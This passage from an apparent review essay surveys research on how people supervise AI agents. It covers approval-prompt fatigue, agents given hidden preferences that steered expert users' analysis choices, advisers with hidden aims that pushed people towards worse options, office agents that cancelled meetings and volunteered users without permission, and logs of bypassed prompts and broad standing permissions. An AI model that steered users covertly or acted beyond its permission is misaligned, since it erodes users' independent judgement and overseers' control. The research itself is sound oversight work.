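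Another explanation is that the prompts gave people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, counts 31 cases in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. The paper's example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run anything hidden in the script, so even a careful reader could not tell from the prompt what it would do.

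The remedy depends on the explanation: users who have stopped looking need a reason to look again, but a description of the command's effects would help those who do not understand it. Anthropic's study recorded only whether testers approved the command, so it cannot be used to distinguish between the explanations. Asking testers afterwards what they had just approved would help to distinguish those who had not read the command from those who had not understood it.

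### Decisions that users keep but do not shape

Users can also lose influence over a decision they pay real attention to. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of estimating what effect something has had. Participants spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating a farm advisory service for a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

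*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible answers. For example, participants decided whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and whether to assess all the member farms or only those enrolled in the service. For each choice, a coin flip determined which answer the participant's agent would favour. According to a German report on the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

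Participants chose the agent's preferred answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the coin flip changed the proportion who chose a given answer by 72 percentage points. Afterwards, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent's randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's four earlier preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Participants formally made the final decision, but the agent had already done much to determine it by influencing their choice of measure and method.

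Participants were not necessarily wrong to follow the agent, since both answers were defensible each time and the agent was good at the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. But the agent's skill at running an analysis is a weak reason to let it choose what to measure, because that choice depends partly on what the cooperative values.

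People may also follow an adviser towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, yet at least three-quarters of participants called them helpful.

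The researchers in the analysts' trial instructed the agent to take sides, which is unusual. They used only one task, with invented data from a field that participants did not know, and registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. Agents do have preferences without being told to take sides. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. However, the trial does not show how hard an ordinary agent would argue for its preferences.

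Experience seems to offer limited protection. IT之家 reports that research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in a trial with 50 people, which could easily be too few to detect a modest difference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's work, but finished less.

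A mail agent that asks before every deletion has already decided which messages to propose, so an "ask" setting ensures that the user consents but does little to ensure that they decide independently. Approving the agent's list may be enough if the user only wanted to prevent unauthorised deletions, but not if they wanted to apply their own judgement.

### Remedies for inattentive approval

Changing a warning's appearance has the best evidence. In the app store experiment, it made students 21 percentage points more likely to reject a risky app after three weeks, although their performance still declined. Moving the buttons may also help. In a 2007 experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, people ignored warnings less often in risky situations when the options appeared in random positions. However, a coding agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and varied designs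 might lose their effect much faster at that rate. They also make people look at a command without helping them understand it.

Asking users less often addresses habituation more directly. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared four frequencies in 2014 and found that showing a dialog more often cut the proportion of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. Breaks from warnings may also help. In the app store, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, though this result was not quite significant on a conventional two-sided test (*p* = 0.057).

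Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the selective agent did not help people stop more leaks, although the conversation was too short to cause much of the fatigue that fewer prompts might relieve.

Researchers have proposed forced reflection more often than they have tested it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should add friction at strategic points, and that organisations should train people to recognise fatigue and rotate them out of supervision. Their position paper draws on research into automation and does not test these proposals on an agent's users. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but their trial did not compare these approaches with the agent it used.

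In the trial, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick. That is less than the overall 86%, so forming a view beforehand may offer some protection, although participants who took a side early may have been more confident or knowledgeable to begin with. Most of them still switched, so asking for the user's opinion and then arguing against it could be a rather weak safeguard.

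Telling people about the risks looks even less promising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did. This held for six of seven types of action, after adjusting for how much the developers used agents. Developers who approve carelessly may run into more incidents, so the finding does not show that awareness makes people careless. It does suggest that knowing about the danger is not enough to make people read the prompt.

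A classifier can also reduce the number of prompts by handling most actions and passing the rest to the user. This arrangement depends on users rejecting the dangerous actions they are sent. In Anthropic's table, the classifier recognised 937 commands as dangerous and blocked them. If it had sent them to the testers instead, and the testers had answered as they did in the study, they would have approved 800. Users might pay much more attention to a rare prompt, particularly one that explains why the classifier flagged the command, but the study did not test that.

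The same doubt applies to Claude Code's practice of returning to manual approval after repeated blocks, which brings the user back just after the agent has attempted several actions that the classifier considered unsafe. Researchers could test this practice with Anthropic's method by letting testers work for an hour with almost no prompts, then showing them one dangerous command with the classifier's reason for stopping it. If most testers still approved it, blocking the action outright would be the safer design.

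## Field studies of phones, thermostats, cars and office assistants

An hour-long experiment can show whether people read a prompt, but not whether the limit they chose still works a month later. By then, a limit that seemed right on the first day may be failing. The user may have made a poor choice at the start and never revisited it, or the software may be applying the limit in a situation the user did not have in mind. The user may also have stopped watching what the limit lets through, or may now want something else.

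Suppose someone clicks "always allow" for archiving in January, meaning to approve only one batch of newsletters, and never notices the mistake. In February they rent a flat, and the agent archives the new landlord's messages under the same permission. By March they no longer open the agent's daily report. In April they start looking for a job and want to keep every recruiter's email, which they used to consider clutter. A reminder to review the settings might have caught the January mistake, but keeping the landlord's messages out of the archive in February required a narrower permission.

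Researchers have followed people's choices over days, weeks or months with phones, browsers, thermostats, cars and an early kind of office agent.

### Permissions applied in a new context

In 2014, Android asked for permissions when the user installed an app, and the answer covered whatever the app did afterwards. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources. For about 75% of these requests, the user had no sign that the app was running.

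At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when an app had requested something sensitive, such as their location or text messages. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they judged. They objected to 29% of requests from apps they could see, compared with 43% from apps they couldn't. Visibility still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for the app and the person, so a dislike of background apps does not fully explain the difference.

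Participants lost nothing by blocking a request, because the week was over. Many also misunderstood the requests. They had correctly guessed what the app was asking for in only 24% of the cases where they wanted to block it. About half of their objections were that the app did not need the data, and they may have been wrong about that. The 35% therefore measures how much access people found unwelcome, and some of them would have changed their minds after losing a feature.

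Apps made an average of 213 sensitive requests an hour, too many for the phone to ask the user about each one. Later versions of Android ask when an app first requests a type of data, then reuse the answer. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested how well that first answer predicts later ones. The researchers followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed a request that had just occurred. Participants gave 4,224 answers and said they would have refused 60% of the requests.

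A participant's first answer about an app and a type of data matched their later answers about 84% of the time. Slightly more than half of the participants refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of all requests, and their first answers matched 93% of the time. Everyone else's matched 64% of the time. For comparison, someone who refused 70% of requests at random would match their own first answer 58% of the time.

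Wijesekera and colleagues attribute the second group's answers to context because this group, unlike the first, answered differently depending on whether the app was visible. But the match stayed at 64% when visible and hidden apps each had a separate question, which suggests that visibility was not the main reason for the mismatches. Taking account of which app was on the screen raised the match only to 67%. These participants may have been responding to circumstances that the phone did not record. They may also have changed their minds, or answered carelessly because their answers did not affect what the apps could do.

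A model that learned from a person's earlier answers, and from other people's, did better than reusing the person's first answer. After 12 prompts it predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly across all users. For the less consistent group, it cut the error rate by 43% but still got about one prediction in five wrong. For ten of the 131 people, it remained unsure of some decisions, and in that group it was right only about 60% of the time. The remaining errors fall mostly on people who draw fine distinctions, so the overall accuracy makes the problem look closer to solved than it is for them.

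The timing of the first permission prompt also matters. The researchers' earlier work found that 79% of first-time requests revealed nothing sensitive. An app might ask only whether the phone has GPS, get permission, and then read the user's location for months without another prompt. A mail agent could get similarly broad permission by first asking for mailbox access to count the folders.

### Office agents that learned when to act alone

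In Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California, software decided for itself how far a permission extended. In the second half of 2000, agents ran around the clock to help members of a research group coordinate their meetings. An agent could postpone or cancel a meeting if its user was running late, and it could volunteer its user to give a presentation.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version learned when to act alone. During training, the agent asked its user what to do about a meeting and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers, it learned one set of rules for choosing an action and another for deciding when to ask. Each user was in effect granting standing permissions through examples, and the agent had to infer which decisions those permissions covered.

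At first, an agent that had learned to ask the user would wait indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues waiting in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted on its own if the user had not answered.

Some of the results were embarrassing. One agent cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired. An agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, after generalising from a few examples and then receiving no answer in time.

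More training might have taught the first agent that directors are different, but it would not have fixed the time limit, which let the agent act without permission when the user was away. The repeated postponements are a different problem. Each one followed a rule that the agent had learned correctly, and a single five-minute delay is harmless, but nobody had approved 50 of them. Allow and ask rules for AI agents have the same weakness if they are applied to each action separately.

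The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, which plans a sequence of steps by comparing the expected harms and benefits of each course of action. The new agent could ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting briefly to allow time for an answer, or act alone, which it did only when waiting longer would do more harm. It considered the inconvenience to other people at the meeting and assigned a very large penalty to wrongly volunteering someone for a presentation. This approach is close to Horvitz's cost rule but also accounts for time and the effects on other people.

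Scerri and colleagues report that the redesigned agents never repeated the serious mistakes, although they sometimes asked a few minutes earlier than the user would have liked. These results are encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the users were a small group that included the system's own developers, and serious mistakes were uncommon even before the change. The redesign also relied on the developers to specify in advance that an unwanted presentation was a bad outcome, which they could do for a handful of actions in an office they knew.

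### Settings that nobody revisits

A setting may stay the same for months because it suits the user or because the user has forgotten about it. For *I do (not) need that Feature!* (2024), Prange, Knierim and colleagues monitored the phones of 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks in 2022. The phones started with 36,904 granted permissions, about 280 per person. When asked about a permission that an app currently held, participants knew the app had it in 49% of cases, wrongly believed it didn't in 21%, and were unsure in the rest. People are unlikely to withdraw a permission they don't know they granted.

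The phones recorded 1,802 withdrawn permissions over the two weeks, about 5% of those granted at the start. People often withdrew several in quick succession. This suggests that they had not entirely forgotten their settings, but Android made some of the changes itself, because newer versions withdraw permissions from unused apps and let users grant access for one occasion only. Participants also knew what the study was about and answered regular questions about permissions. They seem to have been less active in ordinary life, since 84 of them said they used Android's permission manager less than once a month.

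Automatic withdrawal of unused permissions at least protects people who never review them. An AI agent's standing permissions could lapse in the same way after a few weeks without use. This would not help with a permission that the agent uses every day in a way the user dislikes, because daily use would keep it from lapsing.

Learning systems make a forgotten choice harder to spot, because the user may never have made it deliberately. The Nest thermostat builds a heating schedule from the adjustments people make by hand. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with one, ten of whom also took part in a three-week diary study. Participants liked the thermostat overall but found its learning less useful than they had expected. It could not infer why someone had turned the heating up, and people had trouble working out what it had learned.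 Someone who wants an extra degree on the evening a friend visits has no obvious way to mark this as an exception.

Some participants found workarounds that gave them a comfortable temperature, while others stopped correcting the thermostat and put up with what it did. The two outcomes could look alike in the thermostat's data, since a user who has given up makes as few corrections as one who is satisfied. This is a serious problem for any agent that treats a lack of corrections as approval. A follow-up, *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), compared the Nest with conventional thermostats and found that the Nest changed how people controlled their heating, but only for a while. These studies interviewed small groups, so they show that people can give up on correcting a system but not how common this is.

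### Settings that held

The best evidence that people can choose settings they will still want later comes from *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), a study that repeatedly gave participants reasons to reconsider. It tested a privacy assistant with 72 people on their own Android phones. The assistant asked a few questions about the apps a person had installed, matched the answers to a profile of people with similar preferences, and recommended permission settings. According to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, 49 people used the assistant and 23 did not.

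Participants adopted 78.7% of the assistant's recommendations. Both groups then received a daily message about something an app had been doing, such as sharing their location many times. The messages prompted people to review and change other settings, but people changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted on the assistant's advice. Inertia is a poor explanation, because people too passive to change a setting would have left the other ones alone as well. Spice adds that people who used the assistant ended the study more comfortable with their settings than those who didn't.

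The result has limits. A message about data sharing mainly gives people a reason to tighten their settings, so it is a weaker test of settings that are already strict. The follow-up also lasted only days. Wijesekera and colleagues object that the participants were unusually concerned about privacy and comfortable with technology, and that each recommendation covered everything an app did with a type of data, whatever the circumstances. A person can be content with such a setting overall but dislike some of what it permits.

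For AI agents, the assistant's sequence of steps may be more useful than the 5.1% figure. The assistant asked a few questions, proposed specific settings that the user could reject, and then showed what the apps were doing. An agent could likewise propose rules after a short interview and report each week which actions each rule had allowed. The study does not show how much each part contributed to the stability, since everyone who received recommendations also received the daily messages.

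### Warnings that people heed

Users can become less attentive even when a setting is sensible and they still agree with it. Browser warnings provide by far the largest record of how people respond to security interruptions in daily life. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted responses to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome over about two months, using data from people who had agreed to share it. A malware warning means a site may install harmful software, a phishing warning means it may trick visitors into giving away passwords, and an SSL warning means the browser could not verify the site's identity. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite each type of warning.

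| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six browser warnings, most people turned back, whereas testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The browser warnings filled the page and urged people to leave, and a user who left usually lost only one website. An agent's permission prompt normally gives no such advice, and refusing it may hold up work that the user wants finished. The browser figures are evidence that people don't approve everything by reflex, but not that an agent's prompts could achieve similar refusal rates.

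Several of the reasons for Chrome's 70.2% have little to do with carelessness. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, but a harmless site that was badly configured could easily set off an SSL warning, so overriding one was often reasonable. Chrome also did not let users override SSL warnings on some important sites, including PayPal and Google, which excluded from its statistics the cases in which people would probably have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

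Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. A person who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times despite its warning would override nine of ten warnings in Chrome but one of two in Firefox, with the same behavior. A standing permission for an AI agent would distort approval rates similarly. After a user clicks "always allow" for routine actions, they will refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts without having become more careful.

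Extra clicks did less to stop people from overriding browser warnings than the designers expected. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode them more often. In Firefox, 85% of the people who opened the final dialog for an SSL exception confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide when they first see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change the decision. Adding a second "Are you sure?" to an agent's prompts may therefore have little effect.

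Some users plainly thought about what they approved. In 21.3% of the cases where Firefox users opened the exception dialog, they unticked the preselected box that would have made the exception permanent. They were willing to visit the site but not to give it standing permission.

Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue. They overrode the most common kind of SSL error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those overrides took less than two seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they overrode 57.4% and took about a second longer. This is consistent with the laboratory findings on habituation, but the data compare kinds of error rather than the same users over time. The override rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, although the warning stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to changes in which sites triggered it. A rise in approvals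 can therefore reflect either users' fatigue or a change in what they are asked to approve.

### Supervision that fades in cars

Studies of partially automated cars follow the same people over time. These cars can steer and control their speed on some roads, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent 20 volunteers either a Range Rover Evoque, which had adaptive cruise control, or a Volvo S90, which also had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane. They counted drivers as disengaged when they took their hands off the wheel or used a phone or the car's electronics.

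According to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a summary by IIHS, the American insurers' institute that ran the trial, drivers at first showed little or no difference in disengagement between manual driving and either form of automation. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, had a smaller effect.

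The drivers had the same formal authority over Pilot Assist throughout those four weeks, but they supervised it less in the last week than in the first. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reviews the trial and notes that in its second part, drivers were also more likely to be handling electronics when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This makes it harder to argue that they had simply relaxed as they got used to an unfamiliar car. However, the sample was small, and only the Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist. Some disengagement may also have been a reasonable response to learning where the system worked well.

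Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues reported more mixed results in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a longer study that observed drivers for six to eight weeks. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, an AAA Foundation report on a trial of the same length, 30 drivers aged 18 to 55 learned to use one of five partially automated vehicles, then took it home and commuted in it while cameras recorded them.

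Cooper and colleagues advised drivers to use the automation on the interstate whenever they thought it was safe, and the drivers used it more than 70% of the time. The cars issued more warnings as the weeks passed, which is consistent with drivers supervising the automation less. But drivers tended to take back control when the driving became demanding, and they did not become significantly more tired or restless with the automation than without it. They adjusted the level of automation to the conditions, as advocates of adaptable automation hope people will. Laboratory studies have not always found this.

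Drivers had two advantages over the user of a mail agent. They could see heavy traffic ahead, and the car warned them when it detected that they weren't paying enough attention. When a mail agent moves to a riskier part of a task, such as from newsletters to personal letters, the user can't see the change unless the software shows it.

### Wishes that change

A real change in what someone wants is the hardest of the four failures to demonstrate, because researchers have to ask the same person the same question more than once and find out why the answer changed. Prange and colleagues came closest. Besides the withdrawn permissions, they recorded 1,064 cases in which an app gained a permission it had lacked, and they asked participants about some of the changes soon afterwards.

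For 440 grants, the most common reason, given 227 times, was that the person wanted to use a feature of the app. Such a grant does not necessarily mean that the earlier refusal was a mistake. Someone who refuses a messaging app access to the camera in April and allows it in May for a video call may have had no use for the camera until then. Another 117 answers were that the app had asked, and 106 were that the person had not thought about it, so many of these changes are weak evidence of what people wanted.

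The reasons people gave for 682 withdrawals are harder to interpret. They said 357 times that they did not need the feature and 212 times that they were concerned about privacy. Those who did not need the feature may have stopped needing it, or they may never have needed it and were correcting an old mistake. The answers of the less consistent participants in Wijesekera and colleagues' month-long study are similarly ambiguous, since a different answer in the third week might reflect new circumstances or a new preference.

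When a user's wishes have changed, an agent should give more weight to recent decisions and forget old ones, but when only the context has changed, it should keep both and work out when each applies. An agent that treats a week of unusually cautious answers during a house purchase as a new preference will ask too often afterwards. Asking the user whether a decision is "for now" or "from now on" would separate the two cases, though it adds a question. Wu and colleagues' participants mostly chose answers that applied only to the current request, so they seem to have wanted a distinction like this.

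### How AI agents differ

A phone permission covers a known type of data and a thermostat changes only the temperature, but AI agents have a far more open-ended range of actions. Wijesekera and colleagues could test whether an old answer still applied because they could define "the same request" as the same app asking for the same data. Two emails that an agent wants to send may differ in recipient, content and consequences, and someone has to decide which of these differences matter before reusing an approval. The 64% match among the less consistent phone users therefore probably overstates how well one approval predicts the next for a broad permission such as "send email". The agents in Electric Elves made mistakes even though they had far fewer possible actions than today's AI agents.

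Agents also accept limits in ordinary language, which could help users who forget to change their settings. A phone user could not tell Android to share their location with a weather app only while it was on the screen and only during a holiday. An agent's user can write "archive newsletters until I start looking for a job". The instruction states when it applies and when it ends, so the user has less need to remember to change it. But the agent then has to recognise that the job search has begun, perhaps from a single email to a recruiter. If it fails to, the user may assume that the condition is working and stop checking. No field study of phones or thermostats tests instructions that are more precise but less reliably enforced.

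The model behind an agent can also change while the user's setting stays the same. Most of the evidence on fading attention rests on the assumption that people are getting used to something stable. But an update can make an agent more capable, more likely to act without asking or more literal in following instructions. The user's months of experience were with the old model, so the setting may fail even though the user remembers it, the task is familiar and their wishes are the same. This can happen even if the new model performs better on average, because it may make mistakes where the user has learned not to look.

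## Usage records of deployed AI agents

Most of the field studies, apart from the browser counts, followed fewer than 150 people. The companies that run AI agents have logs of millions of sessions in which people were doing their own work. These logs record which settings people used, how they answered prompts and when they stopped the agent, but not why. Most of the published figures are about coding agents, because programmers were the first to adopt agents in large numbers.

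### How settings change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks permission for an action. Users with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, so these users had turned the prompts off themselves. They also had no classifier to approve actions for them, because Anthropic introduced one only in late March, after the study came out (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

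Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, a turn being the work the agent does after a user's message. More experienced people interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions may also rise because people get better at recognising when to intervene. If so, experienced users supervise less often but at better-chosen moments.

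A less favorable reading is that people come to trust the agent and watch it less, as the drivers with Pilot Assist did, and interrupt mostly for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less common reasons were that the person already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their mind about the task (5%). Only some of these interruptions enforce a limit on the agent. Anthropic adds that experienced people may attempt harder tasks, which need more input anyway.

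The two published curves do not show whether the interruptions happened in the auto-approved sessions. Suppose all sessions had the same number of turns, and people came to use more auto-approval without changing how often they interrupted each kind of session. They would then have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others to produce the overall rise from 5% to 9%. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would settle much of the argument. If the rates were similar, people would not be making up for the missing approval prompts by interrupting more.

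The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. This is not necessarily neglect, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which gives people little time to intervene and little work to object to. The longest turns are a better test of supervision. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. Interrupting one of those in time requires someone to be watching, and many people now have several agents to watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

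### Who remains a user

The people with 750 sessions are an unrepresentative subset of those who started using the agent. Anthropic limited both curves to people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or who found the prompts unbearable but did not want to turn them off, would mostly have left before reaching 750 sessions.

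This selection could produce the whole rise in auto-approval without anyone changing their habits. Suppose a fifth of newcomers always use auto-approval and the rest never do. If the first group are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of those who reach it. Someone who never has to answer a prompt can also fit more sessions into a day. The curve alone is consistent with both selection and the steady accumulation of trust that Anthropic describes. Following the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th would distinguish the two.

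Experience with the tool is also different from knowledge of the task. An accountant on their first day with Claude Code may know exactly what a reconciliation script has to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each message from an expert at the task led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expert sessions also succeeded more often. This fits the idea that people who know what they want can safely give the agent more autonomy. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so the ratings are not independent evidence that experts catch more of its mistakes.

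### Supervision after the agent has finished

An independent set of records shows that interruption rates miss a good deal of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. But after about 46% of their prompts, once the agent had finished, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. This rate was much the same when the agent wrote virtually all the code, so even people who delegated the writing were checking the results.

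Checking an agent's work afterwards suits programming, because a developer can discard bad code before adding it to the project. Developers saved only 59% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions. Checking afterwards would be less useful for an email agent, because the user cannot unsend a reply to the wrong client.

The two sets of records differ on whether Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The developers they studied were early adopters who had chosen to make their sessions public, and the turns in their data were shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds. Either difference could affect the result, as could the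 way each study counts questions. Anthropic's finding therefore does not establish that the agent will usually raise doubtful cases with users who rely on it to do so.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In a one-week sample of command-line sessions with Amazon's Kiro, Giri and Raina found that users approved 97.1% of prompts. Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of actions, so users refused about five of every 1,000 actions.

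Many people may well click through prompts by reflex, as Anthropic argues such a high approval rate suggests, but the rate alone cannot show it. If 2% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each answer 10,000 requests, of which 200 deserve refusal.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
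| Makes no mistakes | 200 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches everything bad but is a little fussy | 200 | 100 | 97% |
| Catches as few bad requests as Anthropic's testers | 27 | 273 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 6 | 294 | 97% |

The third row uses the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. The last three reviewers offer very different protection, but a log of their approvals would look the same. An approval rate is informative only with an estimate of how many requests should have been refused. If 10% should have been, people who refuse 3% would miss at least 70% of the bad requests. If only 0.1% should have been, most of their refusals would be of harmless actions that the user did not want.

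Automatic reviewers also approve nearly every action they review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. In manual mode, Codex would have stopped to wait for the user on 720 of them. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. According to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), the reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. These products send different kinds of action for review, so the rates cannot be used to rank the reviewers. OpenAI cites its reviewer's 99% approval rate as evidence that the reviewer is usable, while Anthropic cites a 97% approval rate among people as evidence that they are inattentive. Neither rate is much evidence about judgement until someone checks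 which requests were refused. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because Anthropic knew which requests were dangerous.

### Why people reject plans more often

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants trusted even flawed plans, but those plans were for tasks the researchers had set. People evidently don't accept plans automatically when the work is their own.

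The gap could arise without users scrutinising plans thirteen times as closely as actions, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it over one. If people objected to each choice only 3% of the time, they would reject a plan with 16 independent choices about 39% of the time. A rejection may also be a request for a small change, which is easy to make before the work has begun. Refusing an action halfway through a task delays something the user has already asked for.

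People also seem to care more about the decisions in plans than about those in permission prompts. In Anthropic's study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do the work. A programmer may have a firm view on whether to replace a login system but no opinion about which command the agent uses to list the files in a folder.

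This makes plan approval look like a good place to ask people what they want. But the 39% figure doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. Finding that out would require comparing the rejected plans with the accepted ones to see which would have gone wrong.

### Standing permissions and bypassed prompts

Many people have stopped answering most approval prompts. In Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, which skips nearly all of them. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with the equivalent setting, which trusts every tool. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but the second choice can be much narrower, such as permanently allowing one test command.

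By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean almost everyone with a rule had a broad one, or only of users who wrote rules, which would mean about half did.

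Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One staff member had given standing permission to a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off.

The security company UpGuard (2026) made an outside count from 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code:

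| Rule in the settings file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Allows `find`, a file search that can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| Allows `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| Allows `git push`, which uploads code | 19.7% |
| Allows any Python program | 14.5% |
| Denies anything at all | 1.1% |

The Python figure is well below Anthropic's 43%, but the two counts differ in several ways. UpGuard counted files, each covering one project, so a person with five projects might have a broad rule in only one. Its files also date from January or earlier, and Anthropic's figure includes other languages. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published them may have been less careful than most.

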